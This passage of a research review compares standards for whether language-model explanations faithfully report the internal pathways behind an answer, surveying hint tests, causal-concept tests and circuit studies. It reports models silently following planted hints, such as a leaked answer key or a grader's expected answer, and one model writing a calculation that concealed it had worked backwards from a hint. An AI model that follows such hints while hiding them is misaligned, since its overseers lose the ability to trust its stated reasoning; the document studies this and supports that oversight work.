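In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) offer the closest working test of the standard. They compare the parts of a question that most affect a model's answers with the parts its explanations cite. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, the model still preferred the woman, now the other applicant, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

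To test this systematically, Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question and to rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. They put the original and each edited version to the model under test 50 times. The causal effect of a concept $C$ is how far the edits shift the model's answers, on average:

$$\text{effect}(C) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\text{answer} \mid x'_j)\,\|\,P(\text{answer} \mid x)\big)$$

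Here $x$ is the original question and $x'_1, \dots, x'_k$ are the versions with $C$ edited. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Because 50 responses give a noisy estimate, Matton and colleagues pooled information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

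GPT-4o also judged which concepts each explanation implied were influential. A question's score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them, so 1 is perfect agreement. The averages below come from 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
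|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model did best on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used the same measure in *Towards Transparent Reasoning* and got 0.61 for GPT-4.1-mini on social bias questions with one style of prompt and 0.25 with another. They had only 20 questions, and the intervals again overlap.

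The dominant-pathway standard concerns only the strongest concept, so the results for single questions allow a more direct check than a correlation over all the concepts. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. Each cell gives a concept's causal effect, followed by how often the explanations cited it.

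| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |

GPT-4o clearly fails this standard because its explanations never cited wealth, which had by far the largest effect. The model usually declined to choose, but it often picked the man asking for help once the edit removed any mention of wealth. GPT-3.5 passes because its explanations always cited the strongest concept, although they almost never cited wealth, which had three quarters as much effect. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the three effects are equal to two decimal places, so there is no strongest concept for an explanation to name.

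All of this ranks concepts in the input, not internal pathways. In the Dallas example, recall and derivation both start from the city's name, so replacing "Dallas" would disrupt both and produce one score for the city rather than one for each pathway.

Editing one concept at a time has the same weakness as ablating one pathway at a time. One medical question describes a patient as anorexic and mentions that she refuses meals and thinks she is fat. Deleting the word "anorexic" had little effect on any of the three models, although their explanations always cited the eating disorder. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models inferred the disorder from the other details. If so, the test penalises explanations for citing something that influenced the answer. They propose editing related concepts together in future work.

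In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked whether the factors that models cite are the strongest ones. They had eight configurations of recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models match clients with financial advisors and rate the risk of prompts. Each model had to name the three factors that most influenced its decision. The researchers scored a factor's necessity by how often changing it changed the decision, and its sufficiency by how often the decision stayed the same when they kept that factor and removed the other changeable information.

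In the advisor task, an uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited one in about 58% of responses, whether measured by necessity or sufficiency. In the risk task, this happened in 26% of responses for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors with high sufficiency scores, but it didn't steadily improve the order in which the model listed them.

The two scores often differed on which cited factor was strongest. Their rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task, depending on the model. The worked example shows a similar difference. Recall is strongest when each pathway runs alone, but all three pathways tie when each is removed in turn.

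### When no pathway leads

Recall and derivation get equal credit when the value function records only whether the answer appears. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) works out the general case for a group of AI models that succeeds on a problem if any member solves it, and finds that every model that solves the problem gets an equal Shapley share. Averaging these shares over many problems ranks the models, but the ranking doesn't show which model contributed most to any single answer.

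People might see a tie here too. Miller describes Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, which equals $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the cause. The answer "Austin" depends on either recall or derivation once the other is off, so each scores one half. In an experiment with a team game, this measure was better at predicting how players assigned responsibility than a simple test of whether the result would have changed without each person.

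Small leads cause a different problem, because they can reverse when the value function changes. Suppose the model instead has one pathway that favours Texan cities and another that favours state capitals, and that their contributions add up. The invented numbers below show what each pathway adds.

| Measure | Texas pathway | Capitals pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "Austin" | 5 | 4 |
| Score of "Houston" | 4 | 1 |
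| Score of "Sacramento" | 1 | 3 |
| Margin of "Austin" over "Houston" | 1 | 3 |
| Margin of "Austin" over "Sacramento" | 4 | 1 |

The Texas pathway has a narrow lead when only the score of "Austin" is measured. It loses that lead when the rival is Houston, another Texan city, but keeps it when the rival is Sacramento, another capital. Miller's review offers a partial defence of the view, because it finds that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. "Why Austin and not Houston?" and "Why Austin and not Sacramento?" are different questions with different correct answers. This defence works only if the person asking has a rival in mind, and it doesn't help when the ranking changes because of the formula used to assign credit. *Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering* (2023) notes that two such formulas, Shapley and Banzhaf values, can rank the facts behind a database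 answer differently even for a simple query.

The hardest case for the standard is 36 + 59, where the two pathways also tie but the model needs both. A rule that lets an explanation name any pathway tied for strongest would give a sensible result for "Austin", but for the sum it would accept an explanation that mentions only the last digit.

### Possible repairs

One reply is to require a minimum lead, but any particular figure is somewhat arbitrary. Recall has 1.75 times derivation's credit by Shapley values and 1.67 times by Banzhaf values, so a required ratio of 1.7 would make recall dominant by Shapley values only. It is safer to call a pathway dominant only if it leads under several reasonable value functions and ablation methods. Recall does fairly well on this test because no order-preserving rescaling of the margin can put derivation ahead, although the all-or-nothing version produces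 a tie.

Another reply is to accept "no pathway dominated" as the correct explanation. This is honest and would suit Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer to the bake-sale question. But someone who asks how the model reached its answer still needs to hear about the pathways involved, and the standard doesn't specify which ones to describe. If redundancy is as common in neural networks as some researchers think, this problem would arise often.

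The best reply to the 36 + 59 case is to group pathways that only work together. The size estimate and the last digit then count as one pathway, which gets all the credit, and an explanation must describe both. A grouping rule is necessary anyway, because the ranking depends on how finely an analyst divides the computation. If the analyst splits recall into two steps that are useless apart but leaves derivation whole, each half of recall gets 1.25 and derivation ranks first with 2.75.

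It is harder to decide which pathways to group when only one depends on the other. The cue has no effect without derivation, which can produce "Austin" without the cue. If the rule groups only pathways that need each other, the cue stays separate and recall is the strongest. If one-way dependence is enough, derivation and the cue together reach the full margin of 6, just as recall does, and the two routes tie at 3 each.

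## The view that it must name every pathway above a threshold

Under the threshold standard, an explanation must name every pathway that contributes more than a set share to the answer. This applies even when no pathway ranks first, either because two tie or because the answer depends on both. For 36 + 59, the size estimate and the last digit each get half the credit for the answer, so an explanation that mentions only the last digit fails at any threshold below 50%.

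### All causally important factors

Barez and colleagues come closest to defending this standard outright. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies "all causally important factors" and correctly describes how those factors relate to one another. They derive this from four requirements:

- *Causal relevance*: each step matters to the answer. A step fails if someone can replace it with its negation and the model still gives the same answer.
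- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the stated reasoning. Suppose a model has to add the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13, and the prompt contains a false hint that they total 32. If the model works through the problem and then writes 32 without mentioning the hint, its stated steps are not the real reason.
- *Completeness*: the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the answer.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the standards that apply to it, such as logic or law.

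Soundness fits badly with the other three requirements. Barez and colleagues say that it isn't strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, but then describe all four requirements as jointly necessary. A faithful explanation of a bad inference has to include that inference, so soundness seems to be a requirement for good reasoning rather than for faithful explanation.

The threshold comes from the requirement that an explanation be complete. Barez and colleagues want a simplified causal model that keeps the important parts, not a verbal account of every internal computation, and they cite Fleisher's defence of idealisation in support. But they don't specify how much a pathway must contribute to count as important, so any numerical threshold is a reconstruction of their view.

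Barez and colleagues state the view most clearly when they contrast faithfulness with a weaker standard, a "causal" chain of thought, in which each written step corresponds to internal activity that measurably affects later steps and the answer. Faithfulness is stricter because it requires the model to verbalise all the important pathways. In the worked example, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" could be a causal chain of thought, since derivation contributed to the answer, but it would not be faithful because it omits recall. Barez and colleagues still see some value in such an account, and describe chains of thought that leave out a shortcut as "lossy, not false".

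Their main argument for completeness is that people can rely on a complete explanation to understand or predict what the model does. The worked example supports this. Across the eight combinations of pathways, whether recall and derivation are running accounts for 91% of the variation in the margin, compared with 53% for recall alone. Knowing both is also enough to predict correctly, in all eight cases, whether "Austin" appears.

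One objection is that nobody expects people to explain their own decisions this fully. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields people can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide objectives, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations but not a person's thoughts. They also found that many researchers already depend on explanations being faithful. When they used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, 21.7% relied on that reasoning as an account of the model's internal computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

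These replies show why a high standard would be useful, but not that models can meet it. Barez and colleagues themselves argue that a single sequential narrative can capture at most one of many simultaneous pathways, which seems too strong. In their example, a model asked for the square root of 144 might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply an algorithm and match the question to similar ones from training, and one sentence can mention all three. The harder problem is getting the model to report pathways that its usual style of explanation leaves out.

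### Choosing a threshold

In the worked example, Shapley values give recall (R) 58% of the margin, derivation (D) 33% and the cue (C) 8%. A 10% threshold requires an explanation to name recall and derivation, and a 5% threshold adds the cue. The table shows how the requirement changes with the threshold and the measure of credit. The Banzhaf credits are rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Threshold | Shapley, margin | Banzhaf, margin | Shapley, whether "Austin" appears |
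|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | R, D, C | R, D, C | R, D |
| 10% | R, D | R, D, C | R, D |
| 40% | R | R | R, D |
| 60% | None | None | None |

Whether an explanation must mention the cue at a 10% threshold depends on the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values. At a 40% threshold, the choice of value function determines whether it must mention derivation.

There is also no obvious way to choose the threshold. Zheng and Raskutti describe a similar problem in statistics, where researchers often select a model's variables by ranking their Shapley scores and applying a cutoff they chose themselves. Such methods generally have no formal guarantee of selecting the right variables.

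The standard also needs a rule for pathways that work against the answer. A pathway that lowers the margin gets a negative share, which can never exceed a positive threshold, however large the effect. But it is causally important in Barez and colleagues' sense, because the margin would have been larger without it. Comparing the absolute value of each share with the threshold would include such pathways when their effects are large enough.

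### Hint tests

Most of the evidence on whether models meet this standard comes from hint tests, which apply it to one factor at a time. A hint that changes the answer contributed enough to matter, so the explanation must mention it. In an early hint test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the pattern pointed to wrong answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) placed several kinds of hint in the prompt, and their tests produced the low acknowledgement rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

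*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended Chen and colleagues' test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%. It varied by kind of hint and by model, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

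| What the hint claims | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answers, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the rates differ because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have been updated.

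Different ways of judging the same explanations give very different results. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4% from a search for set phrases, and 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the remaining cases. The methods differ mainly in whether an explanation only has to mention the hint or has to give it as a reason for the answer. For the professor hint, the phrase search and panel accepted 883 explanations that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that it accepted. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. A threshold standard therefore needs to define what counts as naming a pathway, as well as which pathways to name.

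This view also needs to specify which text counts as the explanation. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so someone who reads only its final answers would judge it very differently from someone who reads its reasoning.

Researchers have occasionally looked at how a hint acts inside a model. Barez and colleagues describe one case, which Lindsey and colleagues traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to solve a trigonometry problem after seeing a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a calculation that appeared to arrive at 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would give 4.

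Passing a hint test is weak evidence that an explanation is complete because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model can acknowledge the hint and leave out other important factors. The test also avoids cases of redundancy. The model chose a different option without the hint, so no other pathway was enough to produce the hinted answer. In the worked example, by contrast, the model still answers "Austin" when the cue is removed, so a hint test would not count the cue as an influence.

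Models may be less likely to acknowledge hints that agree with what they would have answered anyway. Young cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Redundancy could explain part of that gap, since a model that can solve a puzzle needs a helpful hint less, but the model may also be more inclined to mention a hint that looks wrong. Critiques of hint tests, such as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, would class many explanations that omit a hint as incomplete rather than unfaithful, but the threshold standard treats an explanation with a large enough omission as both.

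### Information that bypasses the written reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted a test that doesn't require planting a hint. They divide a response into the prompt $P$, the chain of thought $C$ and the answer $A$. In a faithful response, the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the chain of thought instead of going around it. They require three properties:

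- *Sufficiency*: the chain of thought alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- *Completeness*: given the chain of thought, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- *Necessity*: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

Completeness means that $I(P;A \mid C)$ is close to zero, where

$$I(P;A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. Suppose someone who has read only the chain of thought considers two answers equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty, and also reading the prompt removes that uncertainty. The prompt then contained one bit of information about the answer that the written reasoning did not, as happens when a model follows a hint without mentioning it.

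Jia and colleagues' completeness property can be read as a threshold standard that treats every route around the text as a single pathway and requires that pathway to contribute almost nothing. It is more lenient about redundancy than Barez and colleagues' version, though it sounds stricter. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" before answering, the text leaves no uncertainty about the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is zero. Since $I(P;A \mid C)$ cannot be larger than $H(A \mid C)$, the explanation counts as complete even though recall contributed more than derivation. Any perfectly sufficient chain of thought is therefore also complete, although Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent.

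The explanation may fail the necessity requirement, because the model could still recall "Austin" if someone deleted the text. But it would fail because the model didn't need the text, not because the text omitted recall. Adding "I also remembered the answer" would satisfy Barez and colleagues' requirement to name recall without making the text any more necessary.

Jia and colleagues measure completeness and necessity in two ways. First, they hide either the prompt or the chain of thought from the part of the model that writes the answer, and measure how much the answer probabilities shift. Second, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word, then what share of that sensitivity comes from the prompt and what share from the chain of thought.

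These measures were validated by comparing two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency measure and both sensitivity measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. But the necessity measure based on hiding the chain of thought ranked the models in the wrong order, because hiding it shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less.

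Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is biased. One possible reason is redundancy, since a model that writes down a hint has it in two places, and hiding the chain of thought still leaves the hint in the prompt. The successes are also limited evidence, because a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time. The comparison uses acknowledged hints as its criterion, so it doesn't test whether the measures detect other omitted pathways.

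They also used the idea to change how models learn. In one method, only computation at chain-of-thought positions contributes directly to weight updates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. Ordinary training made the model less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed, whereas after training with the new method, its reasoning showed at least implicit signs of the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one. The new method did not reduce the hints' influence, since both versions followed wrong hints about equally often.

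### Dilution and splitting

Redundancy causes a more basic problem for any fixed threshold, because pathways that duplicate one another share the credit. Suppose twelve pathways are running and each would produce the answer alone. Each gets a Shapley share of one twelfth, or 8.3%, so an explanation could satisfy a 10% rule without naming any pathway.

At any threshold, the rule may not require an explanation to name a single pathway if there are enough of them. With $n$ equal pathways, each has a share of $1/n$, so a 10% rule requires none to be named once there are ten, and a 1% rule requires none once there are a hundred. The explanation can therefore disclose less about an answer that has more independent support inside the model. Even when the shares are unequal, a 10% rule can never require more than nine pathways, provided that none has a negative share, because ten shares above 10%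 would add up to more than the total.

Dilution can also come from how an analyst counts pathways. If the value function records only whether "Austin" appears, recall and derivation each get half the credit, and a 40% rule requires naming both. Now suppose recall consists of two identical copies, each sufficient to produce the answer, and the analyst lists them separately. Each of the three pathways then gets a third of the credit, and the 40% rule requires naming none of them.

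With the margin as the value function, splitting recall in the same way changes every share.

| Pathway | Share with one recall pathway | Share with two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 58% | 37.5% each, 75% together |
| Derivation | 33% | 21% |
| Cue | 8% | 4% |

Splitting the recall pathway into two copies reduces derivation's credit, although derivation itself has not changed. If the pathways are switched on in random order, derivation has a one in two chance of coming on before a single recall pathway, but only a one in three chance of coming on before both copies. A rule that explanations must name every pathway with more than 25% of the credit would require them to mention derivation before the split but not afterwards.

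In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for a model's inputs. They compare two models that behave identically on realistic data, one with two inputs and the other with an exact copy of one input added. Adding the copy changes the credit of both original inputs. The duplicated input's original credit equals neither the credit of one copy nor the total for both. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the analyst has to decide what counts as a separate player in the Shapley calculation, and that two fairness auditors could reach different figures for the same system because they decided differently. An organisation that wanted to keep a pathway out of an explanation could divide it until each part fell below the threshold.

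Duplicating a pathway shrinks its share but doesn't eliminate it. *What makes you unique?* (2021) uses Shapley values to measure how much each variable helps to single out an individual in a data set. It finds that copying a variable lowers its score, but never to zero unless the variable was useless to begin with. A rule that required an explanation to name every pathway with a positive share would therefore be unaffected by dilution. It would also require the explanation to mention the cue and everything else that ever makes a slight difference, which is the exhaustive list that Barez and colleagues wanted to avoid.

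### Grouping pathways and adjusting the threshold

The natural reply to splitting is to group pathways by function before measuring their shares. The two copies of recall then count as one pathway, recall and derivation each get half the credit, and the 40% rule again requires the explanation to name both. Grouping also suits explanations in words, because it avoids repeating the same description for every copy.

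Grouping works for exact copies but leaves open how similar two pathways must be to count as one. Recall and derivation both retrieve facts about Texas, so a broad enough grouping would merge them and attribute the whole answer to a single pathway. An explanation could then pass by stating only that the model retrieved a fact, without specifying whether it recalled the answer or derived it. Grouping also doesn't help if the twelve pathways are different computations.

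Labels for what components do are an imperfect guide to grouping them. Grouping by label would separate the induction head and the duplicate-token head in GPT-2 small, which Aghilar and colleagues found appear to substitute for each other.

Kumar and colleagues discuss another proposal, by Frye and colleagues, that uses causal order. If one input fully determines another, the method considers only the orders in which the cause is turned on before its effect. The redundant effect then gets no credit, and including it doesn't change the other inputs' shares. This would help with a pathway that only relays another's result, but not with two copies of recall that run side by side, because neither causes the other.

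Another reply is to set the threshold according to what is at stake. A 30% threshold might be enough for a question about geography, while a medical recommendation might require 5%. The threshold could also depend on what a pathway does. A pathway that uses a patient's race or a stolen answer key may deserve a mention at 3%, even if a harmless one at 10% does not. This fits Barez and colleagues' view that the need to test explanations depends on how people use them. It also makes the arbitrariness of the number less troubling, since people often set safety margins without an exact theory.

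Lowering the threshold only raises the number of pathways that credit must be split across before none of them has to be named. It might be better to apply the threshold to a total, requiring the named pathways to account together for at least 80% of the credit. In the worked example, recall and derivation together account for 92% of the margin, so naming both is enough. With three equal pathways, the explanation has to name all three, and with twelve it has to name ten. This rule is harder to evade by splitting credit among pathways, but it still depends on how the analyst measures credit, and it gives no reason to choose one set of ten over another.

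### Making mentions track influence

The remaining reply is to drop the cutoff and require explanations to mention factors more often the more they influence the answer. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues developed this idea in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) to fix an earlier test by Atanasova and colleagues, which inserts a random word into a question and requires the explanation to mention that word if the model's answer changes. Siegel and colleagues pointed out that a model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The test may also count a word as influential if it raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it raises it from 1% to 49%.

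They measure a word's influence by the total change in the answer probabilities,

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of answer $x$ before and after the insertion. In one example, Llama 2 had to judge whether a sentence about people in a carriage pulled by four horses implied that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" produced a change of 0.7, and the model then explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many such insertions, between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it. Repeating the question no longer helps, because the explanation then mentions influential and unimportant words equally often.

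The two tests can disagree sharply. When the largest Llama 2 model explained its answers to a set of common-sense questions, it left out only 24% of the words that had changed its answer, the best result on any of three sets of questions. But the correlation was only 0.08, because the explanations repeated so much of the question that mentioning a word was little evidence that it had influenced the answer. On sentence pairs like the one about the horses, the model left out more of the influential words (29%), but the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

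Correlation also solves the splitting problem. If the value function records whether "Austin" appears, the credits of recall, derivation and the cue are ½, ½ and 0. Naming recall and derivation gives a perfect correlation with those credits, while naming recall alone gives 0.5. If the analyst splits recall in two, the credit for each of the three routes is one third, but naming all three still gives a perfect correlation because correlation depends only on relative influence.

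With the margin, the result is less helpful. The credits are 3.5, 2 and 0.5, and naming recall alone gives a correlation of 0.87, the same as naming both recall and derivation. Derivation contributed a third of the margin, but mentioning it doesn't change the correlation because its credit happens to equal the average. A cutoff also remains, although the data determine its level. Siegel and colleagues point out that, when an explanation can only mention or omit a word, the highest score goes to explanations that mention exactly the words above some level of influence.

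Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, applied the idea to 62 models, using a simpler score that records only whether the answer changed. Larger models generally scored higher. They also separated hits (mentions of words that changed the answer) from false alarms (mentions of words that did not). Longer explanations tend to produce more of both. Much of the difference between models trained to follow instructions and models that imitated human explanations was due to length rather than to better identifying what had influenced the answer.

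The higher scores of larger models may not reflect self-knowledge either. Siegel and colleagues suggest that if a problem has one natural solution, a capable model may use that solution and also describe it, but only because people would give the same explanation. Their test can also miss redundant reasons. If a question already contains a sufficient reason for an answer, inserting a second one barely changes the probabilities, so the test counts the second reason as unimportant even if the model relies on both. Shapley credits would avoid this, but they require many more interventions for each answer. Siegel and colleagues propose giving models tasks with several plausible routes to a solution, changing the input in ways that affect only some of those routes, and checking whether the models report the ones they used.

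## The view that naming any sufficient pathway is enough

If recall and derivation both lead to "Austin", a model can truthfully explain that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. This explanation fails the dominant-pathway standard because recall contributed more, and it fails the threshold standard at any threshold below 58%. It meets the any-sufficient-pathway standard because derivation ran and would have produced "Austin" without recall.

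### A true account of one route

The argument for this standard is that an explanation can be incomplete and still be true. Someone who says a room is bright because the desk lamp is on isn't wrong just because the ceiling light is on too. Similarly, if a model both derives and recalls an answer, an explanation that mentions only the derivation leaves out information, but it accurately describes a process that was enough to produce the answer.

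The standard also avoids several problems with dividing credit. It doesn't rank pathways, so ties don't matter. Splitting recall into two copies changes nothing, because each copy is still sufficient. When twelve pathways could each produce the answer alone, an explanation has to name one of them, whereas a 10% credit threshold wouldn't require it to name any. For 36 + 59, neither the size estimate nor the last digit is sufficient alone, so an explanation must include both, without needing a special rule for grouping them.

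Once researchers have identified the pathways, checking an explanation also takes little computation. They switch off every pathway it doesn't name and see whether the model still gives the same answer. This takes one run of the model, while computing exact Shapley values for ten pathways takes 1,024. The test must also require that every named pathway was running, because otherwise a model could pass by listing every plausible method.

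### Pathways that ran and backups that did not

That last condition excludes Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying the 1. Carrying would have given 95, but the model didn't do it.

Dormant backups are harder to exclude, because the test for sufficiency can activate them. Suppose the model has a second lookup that stays inactive while recall is running. An experimenter who switches off everything except this lookup also switches off recall, so the lookup activates and produces "Austin". The backup then looks sufficient, although it contributed nothing to the original answer.

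One remedy is to record each pathway's output in the normal run and hold it at that level during the test. This keeps the silent backup inactive, while derivation still produces "Austin". But derivation's recorded output includes the cue's effect on it, so the test no longer shows what derivation could do without the cue.

Pathways that oppose the answer cause a different problem. Suppose a weak pathway adds 3 to the margin of "Austin" over "Houston", a hint adds 4, and another pathway subtracts 5. The model answers "Austin" by a margin of 2. Without the hint, it would have answered "Houston". But with only the weak pathway on, it would answer "Austin", so the standard, read literally, would accept an explanation that mentions only that pathway. A more sensible test leaves opposing pathways on. The weak pathway and the hint are then sufficient only together, and the explanation has to mention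 both.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Researchers who look for circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task, use a similar standard. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. In each gate, one or more components send signals to a single receiver.

- In an *AND gate*, the receiver affects the output only if all the senders are present. The size estimate and the last digit combine in this way for 36 + 59.
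- In an *OR gate*, any one sender is enough. Recall and derivation combine in this way if all that matters is whether "Austin" appears.
- In an *ADDER gate*, each sender contributes its own amount, so removing one weakens the effect. The Texas and capitals pathways in the earlier example add up like this.

Circuit researchers want a circuit to be small. They also want it to be faithful, which Wang and colleagues define as matching the whole model's performance. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every connection in the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. It doesn't matter which one, and adding a second would make the circuit larger without changing its output.

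In circuit research, a circuit that leaves out a redundant pathway is faithful but incomplete. This test of faithfulness is effectively the any-sufficient-pathway standard, although Chen and colleagues apply it to circuits, not to explanations in words. However, circuit researchers often require a circuit to match the strength of the model's output as well as its answer. Derivation alone gives "Austin" a margin of 3, so matching the full margin of 6 would take either recall or derivation with the cue.

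Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it ruins the model's performance. The smallest such circuit needs every connection in the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate, because losing one connection disables an AND gate. By this test, a circuit that contains only the last-digit pathway is complete for 36 + 59. Completeness in this sense therefore does not guarantee sufficiency, and an explanation that met only this standard could describe a process that would never have produced 95. Wang and colleagues' original test, which compares the circuit with the model after many different ablations, is more demanding, but its result depends on which ablations the experimenter samples.

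The usual way of finding circuits handles OR gates badly. It starts with a normal run and replaces one activation at a time with its value from an altered text, a procedure Chen and colleagues call *noising*. Noising one sender in an OR gate has no effect because the other still works. Some methods then keep an arbitrary sender, while methods that estimate effects from gradients can miss all of them. *Denoising* starts from the altered text and restores normal activations. Restoring one sender reactivates an OR gate but not an AND gate.

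Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising. They assign connections that only noising finds to AND gates, those that only denoising finds to OR gates, and those that both find to ADDER gates. This sorting works only if both searches are equally strict; otherwise, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group. They found that in language models, OR gates typically link backup paths with the same function, while AND gates often link different functions that are all necessary.

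Comparing a stated explanation with a published circuit can mislead. If the search that found the circuit kept the recall pathway and dropped the derivation pathway, an accurate account of derivation would look invented. It is safer to test the pathway that the explanation names.

### Explanations that omit a hint

In their critique of hint tests, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava apply the same distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations. They gave three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice questions requiring several reasoning steps, then added hints pointing to an option the model had not chosen. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another put the answer in the question's metadata, and the third marked an option with black squares, as in the prompt's worked examples. When a hint changed a model's answer,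 the model failed to acknowledge the hint about 80% of the time or more, and almost always for the metadata and black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the explanations that had failed. The *filler test* replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and the explanation passes if the answer changes. The *unlearning test* trains the model to forget one written step at a time, and the explanation passes if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without a chain of thought. The table shows how many of the failed explanations passed each test on one set of science questions.

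| Model and hint | Filler test | Unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, professor | 45% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B, metadata | 19% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B, black squares | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, professor | 39% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, metadata | 48% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, black squares | 61% | 97% |

Results varied widely elsewhere. On one set of yes-or-no questions, none of Gemma's 83 failed explanations for the professor hint passed either test. Among larger models, Qwen3 32B passed the filler test in 72% of cases on one question set with black squares, but Llama 3.3 70B passed it in only one of 659 cases with metadata hints.

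The unlearning test's "any step" rule resembles the any-sufficient-pathway standard because an explanation can pass by naming one good step and leaving out the rest. But the rule tests whether the answer depends on that step, not whether the step is sufficient to produce it. If a model forgot that Dallas is in Texas, it would still recall "Austin", so a true account of derivation would fail the unlearning test. If it forgot what 6 and 9 make, it would get 36 + 59 wrong, so an account of the last digit alone would pass. Under the any-sufficient-pathway standard, the first account would pass and the second would fail.

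### How the hint reached the answer

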